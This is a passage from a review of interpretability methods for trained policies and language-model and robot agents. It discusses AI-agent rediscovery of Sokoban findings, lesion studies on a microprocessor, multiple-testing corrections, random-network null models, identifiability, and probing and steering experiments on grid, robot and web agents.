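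The AI agents worked in Station, a simulated research community in which they choose their own projects, run experiments and publish papers for one another. Each run had six agents, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and lasted 300 rounds. One agent supervised the others and discouraged them from abandoning projects early. The agents also had to review their own work periodically, as an outside expert would. At the end, another agent combined the findings into a report.

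Before the runs, Du and Chung divided the original paper into 11 findings. A finding counted as recovered only if the report stated it and gave experimental evidence for it. Station recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings (75.8%) over three runs.

| Type of finding | Number | Average recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form | 4 | 63.9% |
| Intervention | 3 | 60.5% |

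The agents failed to recover the finding that the policy plans in both directions. Assuming they missed it every time, they recovered the other three findings about plan formation roughly 85% of the time. The overall rate fell to 57.9% without the supervisor and the periodic reviews. Without them, agents tended to keep probing for new concepts and were less likely to steer the policy with the concepts they had already found. Two other research systems recovered between 6.1% and 19.2% of the findings, even though they had at least as much time for experiments.

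These percentages partly measure how closely the agents followed the original method. Four of the 11 findings, including two of the three about interventions, concern technique, such as using a probe limited to nearby squares or steering with a vector from the probe. An agent that edited single channels, as Taufeeque and colleagues did, would get no credit for steering with a probe's vector, even if its intervention worked better. The low score for interventions may therefore understate what the agents learned about causes.

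A language model scored the reports. One of the original paper's authors checked six of them without knowing which system had written each one, and agreed with 64 of the model's 66 judgements. But four of the six came from the two systems that recovered very little, and it is easier to agree that a finding is missing than to decide whether an imperfect version of it counts.

Part of the answer may also have been in the AI agents' training data. The original paper came out in April 2025, and the models' training data ends at dates between January 2025 and January 2026. Even the model with the earliest cutoff could have been trained on a 2024 paper in which Taufeeque and colleagues used linear probes to predict the moves of boxes and agents in a DRC.

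Du and Chung reply that the other systems recovered little despite using the same models, and that asking the models directly also failed to produce most of the findings. They give no figures for the direct questions. The agents' mistakes partly support this reply. They missed bidirectional search, which a model that remembered the original paper would probably recall because the abstract mentions it. The agents' near-perfect score on probing is harder to interpret. Probing is a natural first step for anyone given this question, but it is also the part they could most easily have learned from earlier publications. A model could remember which concepts to look for and then collect genuine evidence for them.

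Stephen Chung co-wrote both the original paper and the rediscovery study, helped create Station, and had a part in the list used to decide what counted. Fixing that list before the runs reduces the risk of bias, as does publishing the reports, which others can rescore. An outside team could still have described the task differently or chosen different findings as important.

The study therefore provides some evidence that the main probing and steering results don't depend on the original team's analysis. It provides less evidence about other policies, because the AI agents were given a trained network instead of training their own. A stricter test would use new policies whose mechanisms the experimenters know but have never published. Some of these policies could be ones that don't plan, so that an AI agent repeating what it remembered about Sokoban would give the wrong answer.

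## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

Du and Chung scored their AI agents against published findings about Sokoban policies, but those findings came from experiments and could be wrong. A system that people designed is a more reliable test because its workings are known. Researchers have more reason to trust lesions, correlations and probes on a trained policy if these methods can recover the workings of a designed system, and less reason if they produce convincing explanations where there is nothing to explain.

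Years ago, biologists discussed testing their methods on a system whose workings are known. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells Yuri Lazebnik's question of whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram. Lazebnik's biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and listens. If the radios buzz, the biologist learns that the transistor is necessary for a normal sound, but not what it does.

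### A microprocessor as a model organism

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console. Another team had stripped the casing off the chip with acid, photographed it through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation could run the original games and gave the state of every transistor and wire at every moment.

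Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, then fetches the next. Many instructions use an arithmetic unit to combine numbers held in small stores called registers. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A successful analysis should have led towards this description.

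The chip's "behaviours" were three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so Jonas and Kording studied only the first ten seconds after each game started. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of the lesion | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
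| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

A researcher who didn't know the chip might call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this reading grossly misleading, because transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that any program may need. If Donkey Kong were the only one of the three games to add two large numbers while starting up, a transistor needed for large sums would seem specific to it until someone tested a fourth game that does the same sum. Meyes and colleagues took a similar risk when they inferred the functions of whole layers from three tasks.

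The other analyses went wrong in several ways.

| Analysis | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Strong relationships for a few | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
| Look for correlations between transistors | Weak in pairs, strong across groups of 64 | Brains show the same pattern, but it reveals little about how the parts interact |
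| Average the activity of each region | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future (Granger causality) | Some correct links, such as registers influencing the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Summarize all activity as six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals exist, but say little about how the chip processes information |

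The last result resembles a successful probe. The analysis found a real clock signal, and a researcher could report that the chip "represents time", but that report would leave out the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Jonas and Kording also chose the number six by hand because it gave the patterns that were easiest to interpret, which makes the agreement with known signals less impressive.

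### What might have worked

The study divided neuroscientists when it appeared as a preprint in 2016. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas recalled that some people at a workshop had thought of the idea ten years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison with a brain "provocative, but misleading". Brains contain many backup circuits, respond variably and rewire themselves as they learn. A processor can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". Anthony Zador, by contrast, thought it unclear whether current methods could ever show how a brain computes.

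A trained policy falls between a chip and a brain. Its weights are its program, so one of its units could be specialized for a task in a way that a transistor in a general-purpose chip can't. Ablating that unit might then be more informative than disabling a transistor. But a policy can have backup circuits, which make ablations harder to interpret. Sejnowski's objections are good reasons not to expect identical results from chips and brains, but they don't show that the methods would work on either.

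Jonas and Kording thought they could have done better with different experiments. Lesioning the chip would have been more informative if they had also controlled the code it was running, such as by making it repeat one calculation. Better theories would have been the most obvious help. For example, if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one.

An adder shows how much a precise hypothesis gains. The simplest kind takes two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, and produces

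sum = 1 if exactly one input is 1, otherwise 0

carry = 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0.

There are four combinations of inputs, and each gives two outputs, so the hypothesis predicts eight binary values. A circuit with random outputs would match all eight with a probability of 1 in 256. A match is therefore good evidence if the researcher chose the circuit beforehand, but a researcher who tried 10,000 random circuits would expect about 39 to match by luck. The chip's full adder for eight-bit numbers allows a much stricter test, since it has to produce the correct total for all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

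*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* similarly argues that neural data alone will not explain behaviour, and that researchers need precise hypotheses and carefully designed tasks. Bush and colleagues used both in their Sokoban experiments.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposed a different criterion in reply. Under this criterion, a description of a system is faithful if people can use it to predict the smallest changes that would turn the system's present behaviour into another of their choosing. The changes must be small because replacing the whole system would also produce the new behaviour, without requiring any understanding of the original. The map of lesions fails this test because an experimenter can use it to stop Donkey Kong but not to make the chip do something else. The single activation that redirected Mini and colleagues' mouse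 comes much closer to passing. However, being able to control a network does not by itself show how the unedited network works.

### Joint lesions and an answer key

Fakhar and Hilgetag drew another lesson from the microprocessor, that the problem was lesioning one part at a time. They found support for this in a small network that played Space Invaders, where joint lesions revealed the importance of neuron 0 and single lesions did not. As controls, they fed the network noise instead of the game, which lowered its average score from 337 points to 175, and shuffled its weights, which lowered the score to 129. Their joint-lesion analysis of the network that received noise correctly found no part that contributed to the score.

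Their results also show that two measurements can agree because they share a weakness. They measured how much each single lesion disturbed the correlations between the network's units. The lesions that disturbed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, which seemed to confirm the ranking from single lesions. But both measurements came from removing one part at a time. The ranking from joint lesions showed no such relationship with the disturbance, but it led them to the mechanism.

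Fakhar and Hilgetag had to work out the right answer for the Space Invaders network themselves, because nobody had designed it. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built networks of 24 components with known roles. Three components were critical on their own. Three pairs were redundant, so either member could do the job, and three pairs were complementary, so both members had to work. The rest were replaceable parts with standby copies, parts with weak effects and parts with no effect.

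Let C(i) be the change in the network's output after a lesion to component i, and let C(i, j) be the change after a lesion to both i and j. Their interaction is

J(i, j) = C(i, j) − C(i) − C(j).

Suppose a pair of components contributes 10 units of output. In a redundant pair, lesioning either component alone doesn't reduce output, but lesioning both reduces it by 10, so J = 10 − 0 − 0 = 10. In a complementary pair, lesioning either component alone reduces output by 10, and lesioning both reduces it by no more than that, so J = 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. If the components work independently and their effects add up, J = 0.

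The analysis received all 24 single lesions. One version also received 56 of the 276 possible joint lesions and eight substitutions, in which one component took over from another. It then predicted the rest. The table shows average results for 20 networks. For critical components, a score of 1 means that every critical component ranked above all the others. For relationships between components, the score is average precision, which is 1 if all the true cases rank first.

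| What the analysis had to find | Single lesions only | With joint lesions and substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical components | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Redundant pairs | 0.011 | 0.541 |
| Replaceable components | 0.064 | 0.746 |
| Complementary pairs | 0.011 | 0.016 |

The value of 0.011 for redundant pairs is no better than chance, since it equals 3/276, the share of pairs that are truly redundant. Adding the effects of single lesions implies J = 0 for every pair. Joint lesions greatly improved the result but did not help with complementary pairs. The analysis gave the correct sign of J for only 18.3% of those, and Tomaszewski does not know why.

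Adding up single lesions was still the best way to predict joint lesions overall, with an average error of 0.004 against 0.027 for the model that used joint lesions. Most pairs in these networks hardly interact. On a set of pairs and substitutions chosen because they do, the errors were 0.054 and 0.028. A method can therefore predict most experiments accurately and still miss the relationships that explain how a network works. (A learned model that saw only single lesions had an error of 0.021 on the chosen set, so the joint lesions were not the reason for the improvement there.)

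Researchers have applied the same kind of test to lesion studies of the human brain. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* simulated 41 functions that each depended on one brain region and 50 that depended on two, then compared four methods of inferring the regions from patterns of damage.

### The dead salmon and the problem of many tests

These studies test whether a method can find something that is there. In 2009, a group of neuroscientists tested whether a standard analysis of brain scans would find something that wasn't. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional situations at a statistically significant level, because the researchers had tested many places without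 correcting for the number of tests.

The same arithmetic applies to a layer of a policy. Suppose a researcher tests whether each of 400 units tracks the position of an enemy, and in fact none does. At the 0.05 level, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, so on average

400 × 0.05 = 20

units will seem to track the enemy.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/400 = 0.000125. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but it can also hide real but modest effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/400. The researcher then accepts the first k results. On average, at most about 5% of accepted results should be false. This suits a search for units to study further, where a few mistakes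 do little harm.

Both corrections assume that the original p-values are right, but for policies they may often be wrong. An episode of 1,000 steps doesn't provide 1,000 independent observations, because each state closely resembles the one before. Treating the steps as independent makes p-values too small, so far more than 20 of the 400 units might pass. Using one average per episode is safer for a claim about one network. For a claim about what training usually produces, each trained network counts as one observation, however many episodes it plays. Tomaszewski followed this rule by analysing results by network rather than by lesion.

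### Comparing a trained network with random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks produces false findings like the brain activity that an fMRI analysis appeared to show in a dead salmon. It cites cases where saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In its simplest demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomly initialized version of BERT, a language model. Several patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

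A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations, but not the probe's success, because random layers scramble their input without destroying all the information in it. If "awful" and "superb" produce different activations, a probe can learn which goes with a bad review, even though the network has learned nothing. The probe's accuracy is real, but it doesn't come from training the network.

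The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones that have the same architecture. The researcher applies the same analysis to all of them and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (1 + number of random networks).

If 3 of 99 random networks score at least as high as the trained network, then p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The added ones count the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of being in the top four would be 4%.

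The number of random networks limits how small p can be. With 99 of them, the minimum is 0.01. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p to be at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, which takes at least 239 random networks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three well-known uses of probes, with 100 random networks for each.

| What the probe predicted | Trained network compared with guessing | Trained network compared with random networks |
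|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | Much better at every layer | Not significantly better at any layer |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Better, especially in the middle layers | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia-160m) | Much better | Clearly better by the final layers |

Despite the result in the first row, BERT may still learn something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger test might have confirmed it. For the place names, the random networks kept the trained model's word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words at the input. Embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. So most of what looks like a map of the world was already in the word embeddings.

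A random-weight control rules out the possibility that the architecture, the inputs and the analysis would give the same result without training. It doesn't show that the network uses the property, or that the proposed explanation is the only one that fits. It also can't show that the property comes from the particular task, since training changes a network in many general ways. Comparison with a policy trained on a different game with similar images would be a better test of whether the task matters.

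Random policies also act badly. One may spend the episode bumping into a wall, so its activations differ from the trained agent's partly because it sees different things. Feeding the same recorded observations to both networks fixes this, as it does with ablated agents.

Other null models answer other questions:

| Null model | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Random weights in one part of the network | Does the result depend on what this part learned? |
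| A partly trained network | When in training does the result appear? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Does the result depend on individual units? |
| Shuffled labels | Would the analysis also find a pattern in meaningless labels? |

The control has to suit the claim. Rotating a layer's activations mixes its units together but preserves everything that a linear probe can read from the whole layer, so it would be a useful control for a claim about single units but not for one about the layer. Tomaszewski shuffled the measured results of the joint lesions, assigning them to the wrong pairs. The average error in predicting new lesions rose from 0.014 to 0.074, so the predictions depended on knowing which lesion had which result.

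### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group under "fragility". Its examples are mostly language models and image classifiers, but all four problems also occur in the experiments on policies.

| Failure | Meaning | Example from a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on chance, such as the random seed, or on uncorrected multiple tests | Meyes and colleagues compared layers using one agent per task |
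| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | The regression for ForageWorld explained only a modest part of the agents' choices |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | In the standard T-mazes, an agent could be following the pill or the floor |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and reports another | Decoders that predicted an agent's future position served as evidence of planning |

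More data and better statistics reduce estimation error. A richer class of explanations can fix misspecification, and suitable null models reveal many mismatches. None of these remedies solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest of the four problems.

### When the evidence fits several explanations

The paper defines identifiability by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about a network. Let q be a question, such as which way the agent turns if someone moves the pill. Let T(q) be the true answer and S(e, q) the answer that explanation e gives. The average error of e is

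L(e) = E[D(T(q), S(e, q))],

where D measures the difference between two answers and E averages over the questions that the researcher wants to answer. The problem is identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest average error.

Suppose D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For the agent that followed the floor in the T-maze, "follows the floor" and "follows the pill" both have an error near 0 if every question concerns a standard maze, and adding more standard mazes would not separate them. If one question in ten concerns a maze where the floor and the pill point in opposite directions, the error of "follows the pill" rises to about 0.1, while the error of "follows the floor" stays near 0. Identifiability therefore depends on the questions and the permitted explanations as well as on the network.

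Underspecification is one of two sources of non-identifiability. It mainly affects methods that predict without intervening, such as probes, because many models can fit the same data but make different predictions on new data. Lee and colleagues mention a feature for refusing requests that researchers found using text in chat format, but that did not carry over when they gave the same model ordinary web text.

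Causal methods can fail to identify a single explanation when a behaviour is overdetermined, meaning that several mechanisms in the network are each sufficient to produce it. The two backup units in the invented pole-balancing policy are an example. Suppose a researcher looks for the smallest circuit that keeps the pole up when everything else is off. A circuit with either unit A or unit B alone succeeds. Preferring the simpler circuit does not help, because the two are equally simple and the network treats A and B identically. More ablations of the same kind would only confirm that both work.

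In a different intervention, the researcher sets A to 1 while the pole leans right, when both units would normally be 0. The policy then pushes the cart left, which is the wrong way. An account that includes only B wrongly predicts no effect. Making the same edit to B rules out the account that includes only A. Only the circuit with both units correctly predicts the policy's action every time.

In this example the researcher knew which edits to try. In a large network, backup mechanisms may work only in certain situations, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding the right interventions is an open problem. The effect of an edit is well defined, because the experimenter chooses the edit and measures the result. But that result does not establish that the mechanism is in the edited part, since editing another part might have had the same effect.

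Stricter causal methods have the same weakness. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to patterns of activation, and swap those patterns between inputs to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Incompatible algorithms can all score highly on this test, and a flexible enough matching can make a network appear to have structure it lacks. The paper cites exhaustive searches of toy networks that found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks, and a proof that existing methods of this kind can in general fit explanations to random networks.

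### Proposed reforms and the objections to them

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which behaviour they are explaining, which inputs and interventions they consider, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. It also recommends that they report how well the best explanation fits and how much it varies with the data, the seed and their analysis choices, and that they compare it with suitable null models. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them, not only the one their method returned.

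Psychologists adopted preregistration, larger samples and corrections for multiple tests after many of their published results failed to replicate. Tomaszewski took similar precautions with synthetic networks, fixing nine main hypotheses in advance, keeping pilot runs separate and saving predictions before running the lesions that would test them. Seven hypotheses passed, and the paper also reports the two that failed, including the one about complementary pairs.

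Preregistration limits a researcher's freedom to pick a favourable analysis, but it does not make an experiment informative. Correct predictions about standard T-mazes would favour neither explanation, even if the researcher recorded them before the experiment.

Adding a new kind of intervention can rule out some explanations that had fit perfectly, and it can never make a failed explanation viable again. Nobody can test every combination of units. Tomaszewski tried selecting pairs that seemed informative, but did no better than with random pairs. Increasing the number of random pairs from 4 to 56 reduced the average error from 0.034 to 0.015.

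*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the improvements to methods so far, such as simpler probes and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies, even though some researchers would rather improve their methods than add statistics. It also argues that researchers who think a network implements one true algorithm need identifiability most of all, since otherwise they can't determine from the evidence which algorithm it is. Those who judge explanations by their usefulness still need controls, because without a null model, an explanation can score well on a benchmark even if a random network would have matched it.

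The proposals still let researchers choose questions and permitted explanations that favour the explanation they prefer, as long as they declare the choice. Readers then have to notice that few rival explanations were considered. An explanation can also be unique and correct but too complicated for anyone to follow. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses rather than test them.

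These tests take less compute than it may seem. Random networks need no training, and 20 of them are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Researchers can also reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. For policies, the most compute goes to showing that a mechanism appears in more than one training run, which requires training new agents.

### How much carries over to policies

Of the systems in these tests, only Fakhar and Hilgetag's 19-neuron network chose actions in a game, and it was evolved rather than trained with reinforcement learning. The microprocessor ran games but did not choose the actions in them. BERT and Pythia process text. Tomaszewski's synthetic networks had their roles assigned by hand.

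The points about multiple tests and identifiability are mathematical, so they hold for policies too. These studies don't show how often policies contain redundant mechanisms, which is an empirical question. The results on random language models may be a poor guide to networks that take images as input. A random convolutional network keeps the layout of its input, so some of its channels may respond wherever an object with a distinctive colour appears.

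An untrained copy of the maze-solving network might also have some channels that track the cheese's position. If so, Mini and colleagues' pictures of their eleven channels would be weak evidence of what the network had learned. Their resampling test would still be informative, because it measured effects on the trained agent's choices. Running the untrained copy on the same mazes would show how much of this tracking depends on training.

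## Language-model agents and robot policies

The policies in the experiments so far were mostly small networks, each trained on one game or control task. Many agents that browse websites, write code and operate other software run on language models with billions of weights. Similar models control robots. Researchers can probe, patch and steer these systems too, but the results are harder to interpret.

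### Text as action

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It becomes a policy when a program carries out the commands in its output and returns the results as new text. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write one step of such an agent as

aₜ = π(hₜ, xₜ),

where xₜ is the latest observation, converted into tokens, and hₜ is the agent's memory of earlier steps. This is the same kind of rule as π(a|s), with the text so far in place of the state.

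A language-model agent's action is a string of tokens, such as a command to click a particular link, so the possible actions are practically unlimited. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Once a model has written that it will go up, the probability of the token "UP" is close to 1, even if the model would have chosen another direction on a second run. An experimenter therefore has to run the model many times and count how often it takes an action to estimate that action's probability.

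Activation patching is difficult to use on long episodes. It requires two runs that match except for one controlled difference, but two runs of a web agent soon contain different pages and histories.

Locations are also harder to find in a language model's activations. In the cheese maze and in Sokoban, a high activation at one position in a channel referred to the same position on the board. A language model has a set of activations for each token at each layer, and any of them can carry information about any earlier token. Researchers therefore have to search for where the model stores a location, which may be in several places.

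### A language model in a grid world

A grid task allows a fairly direct comparison between language models and small networks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to reach a goal by the shortest route. The model received the whole grid as text, with one token per square, and moved up, down, left or right. The 300 grids had 7 to 15 squares per side and ranged from open floors to mazes without loops. The model attempted each grid ten times.

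The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. These tests would probably have revealed a strong tendency to head for one corner, like the cheese-maze network's.

The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the model took that route when there was no key, so part of the result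 may reflect a preference for the route.

**Decoded maps.** Arghal and colleagues next looked for a map of the grid in the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to classify the square as agent, goal, wall, open floor or padding. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural-network probe was right 75.7% of the time and a linear probe 39.1%. They concluded that the model stores the map in a non-linear form.

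The linear probe was a poor test of that. Its score for class k is

score_k = u_k · g + a_k x + b_k y + c_k,

where g is the list of activations, (x, y) is the square, and the other terms are learned weights. Within one grid, u_k · g is the same for every square, so the probe can only divide the grid into regions with straight borders. It could not reproduce the scattered walls of a maze however the model stored them. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

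The neural-network probe produced blurred maps, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best guesses for the agent and the goal were less than two steps from the true squares on average, even on the largest grids. After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%.

If the model acts on an inaccurate map, some of its mistakes should be sensible moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures come from a faulty picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But a wrong move can also fit a wrong map by chance, especially in grids with few walls, where two of the four moves are often optimal. Such grids produced the highest figure, 88.4%. Over all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid slightly better (about 87%) than the decoded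 one (82.5%). Comparing its moves with maps decoded from other grids would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

**Decoded plans.** Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right in 41.5% of cases before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards. Its predictions of longer sequences were better before reasoning, when it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1%, but routes often continue in one direction, so a probe that had access only to the rough direction of the goal would also beat random guessing.

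### Readable information that is hard to edit

To test whether the decoded information affects the model's choices, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the grids shared no optimal move and the model moved correctly in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other, either at the grid tokens or at the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map.

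Copying a single layer did not change the model's action in any of 456 runs. Copying all layers at once did, but according to the paper's main text, only for the grid's tokens and the token just before the action. In a control that copied between grids with the same correct move, the action stayed the same in all 144 runs.

The success with all layers doesn't show where the model stores the goal's position. Copying every layer's activations for the whole grid gives the rest of the network what it would have received if the prompt had contained the other grid, which is much the same as moving the goal in the environment.

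Editing a single layer may have failed for several reasons. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, later tokens can take in information from the grid's tokens at every layer. An edit at layer 15 cannot change the information they took in at earlier layers, and an edit at the end of the prompt leaves the original grid available to the layers that follow. The model's written reasoning may also preserve the original decision.

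A probe could read the goal's approximate position from layer 15, but replacing that layer's activations at the same tokens changed no actions. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that an agent uses the information. The map meets the first of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for a representation, that a probe can read it, but nobody has shown that it meets the other two. In Sokoban, by contrast, Bush and colleagues redirected the agent by editing one layer with their probes' weights.

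The language model may still use the map even if editing one copy of the information doesn't change its action, since other copies could compensate. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the information is spread across layers. Copying two neighbouring layers, then four, then eight would show how many layers an edit must cover to change the action.

### Steering a robot arm

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It outputs action tokens, which software converts into motion. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. The result is a policy, even though it may never have received a reward.

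Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons in these models that still correspond to words. A feed-forward layer, one of the main parts of a transformer, has the output

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ,

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed list of weights. By comparing wᵢ with the model's vocabulary, researchers can list the tokens that the neuron makes more likely. One neuron, for example, promoted "slow", "slowest" and "calm". Häon and colleagues chose a group of neurons with a common theme and set their activations to a fixed value while the robot was working. Unlike most steering vectors, this method needs no contrasting examples.

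They first tested it on ten simulated tasks with a model called OpenVLA. The arm moved 27.7% further on average with "fast" neurons activated than with "slow" ones. That comparison alone doesn't show whether the "fast" neurons sped the arm up or the "slow" ones slowed it down. In another test, activating "up" neurons in only the later half of the layers had 88% of the effect of activating them in all layers, while activating them in only the earlier half had 7%.

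The physical tests used a UR5 robot arm and the π₀-FAST model. For the first task, Häon and colleagues recorded 75 demonstrations of the arm putting a toy penguin in a basket. The arm lifted the penguin to a low, medium or high position, but the instruction was the same each time, so the training never linked the heights to words. The researchers then activated six neurons at a time and recorded the arm's maximum height in ten runs per condition.

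Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. Activating six randomly chosen neurons had little effect, so general disturbance probably doesn't explain the result, although the researchers tried only one random set. Adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than activating the "low" neurons. Activating the "high" neurons left the arm close to its usual path, and Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat that path as high. The steering vectors in the cheese maze also worked in only one direction, and no one has established why in either case.

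The second physical test, on speed, had a similar pattern. The "slow" neurons reduced the predicted movement per step, while the "fast" neurons changed it little. At each step, the researchers calculated what every version of the model would do, but the robot executed only the unedited version's action. The test therefore measured the effect on single decisions in states that the unedited policy reached, not how the arm would have moved under an edited policy. Three of the six "slow" neurons promoted "safe" instead of "slow", so the test can't show which idea reduced the predicted movement.

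### Testing a robot's memory

Some robot policies store information from earlier in an episode, or from earlier episodes. A higher success rate with the memory switched on does not show that the robot uses the stored facts, because switching it on also changes the network's computation. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, therefore changed the contents of the memory. They compared pairs of simulated runs with the same task and random seed, and counted how often an edit turned success into failure or the reverse. If ρ_T is the share of outcomes that change when the key fact changes, and ρ_S is the share that change when a different record with the same key fact replaces the original, then

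θ = ρ_T − ρ_S

estimates how much depends on the fact itself. In one experiment, the robot had to pick out a colour it had seen earlier. The results for 388 pairs were:

| Change to the stored memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
| None (exact repeat) | 0% |
| Smallest possible numerical change | 11.9% |
| Different record, same key fact | 13.1% |
| Different record, different key fact | 14.2% |

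Given the middle two rows, the 14.2% is not good evidence that the robot used the remembered colour. A numerical change too small to carry any meaning altered almost as many outcomes, probably because small differences in movement grow as the robot acts on what it sees next. The software that installed this change may also have contributed, since the exact repeats did not use it. Averaged over the two versions of the task, θ was 1.0 percentage point, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.4.

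Changing the key fact turned 33 successes into failures and 22 failures into successes, as calculated from the published percentages. The success rate fell by only 2.8 points, a net loss of 11 runs, so comparing success rates alone would have missed most of the 55 changed outcomes.

The experiment doesn't show that the robot ignores its memory. The colour appeared again before the robot had to choose, so the task didn't require memory. The robot also chose correctly in only 34.0% of runs with three colours and 23.5% with five, compared with 33.3% and 20% from guessing. If a policy hardly uses the colour it can see, an experiment is unlikely to detect whether it uses a remembered one. Some of the replacement records also did not arrive intact at the part of the network that reads the memory.

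Luo and colleagues built a second task, ChainBench, that requires memory. The robot sees which drawer an object goes into, works through unrelated episodes, and then must choose between closed drawers that look the same. With two drawers, the robot chose correctly 53.0% of the time without memory and 100% of the time with it, over 202 trials. The rate of complete success, which includes opening the drawer, rose from 39.1% to 74.3%. A version that was always given the right answer also reached 74.3%, so the remaining failures came from the robot's movements.

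In a further 401 trials, changing the key fact changed every decision, while the smallest numerical change and the same-fact replacements changed none. This shows that the test can detect the use of a fact. However, a simple scripted rule made these decisions from prepared records, so the result does not show whether a learned policy uses its memory in the same way. Luo and colleagues developed their overall framework after collecting the data, and they recommend applying it to new experiments with criteria fixed in advance.

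### Failures of a web agent

Aghzal and colleagues investigated how much of a language-model agent's failure internal analysis could explain, whereas the robot experiments began with a capability. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on live websites and gave it a list of the available actions at each step. Of the 2,071 actions it chose, 32.6% were not on the list. On a car dealer's page, for example, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

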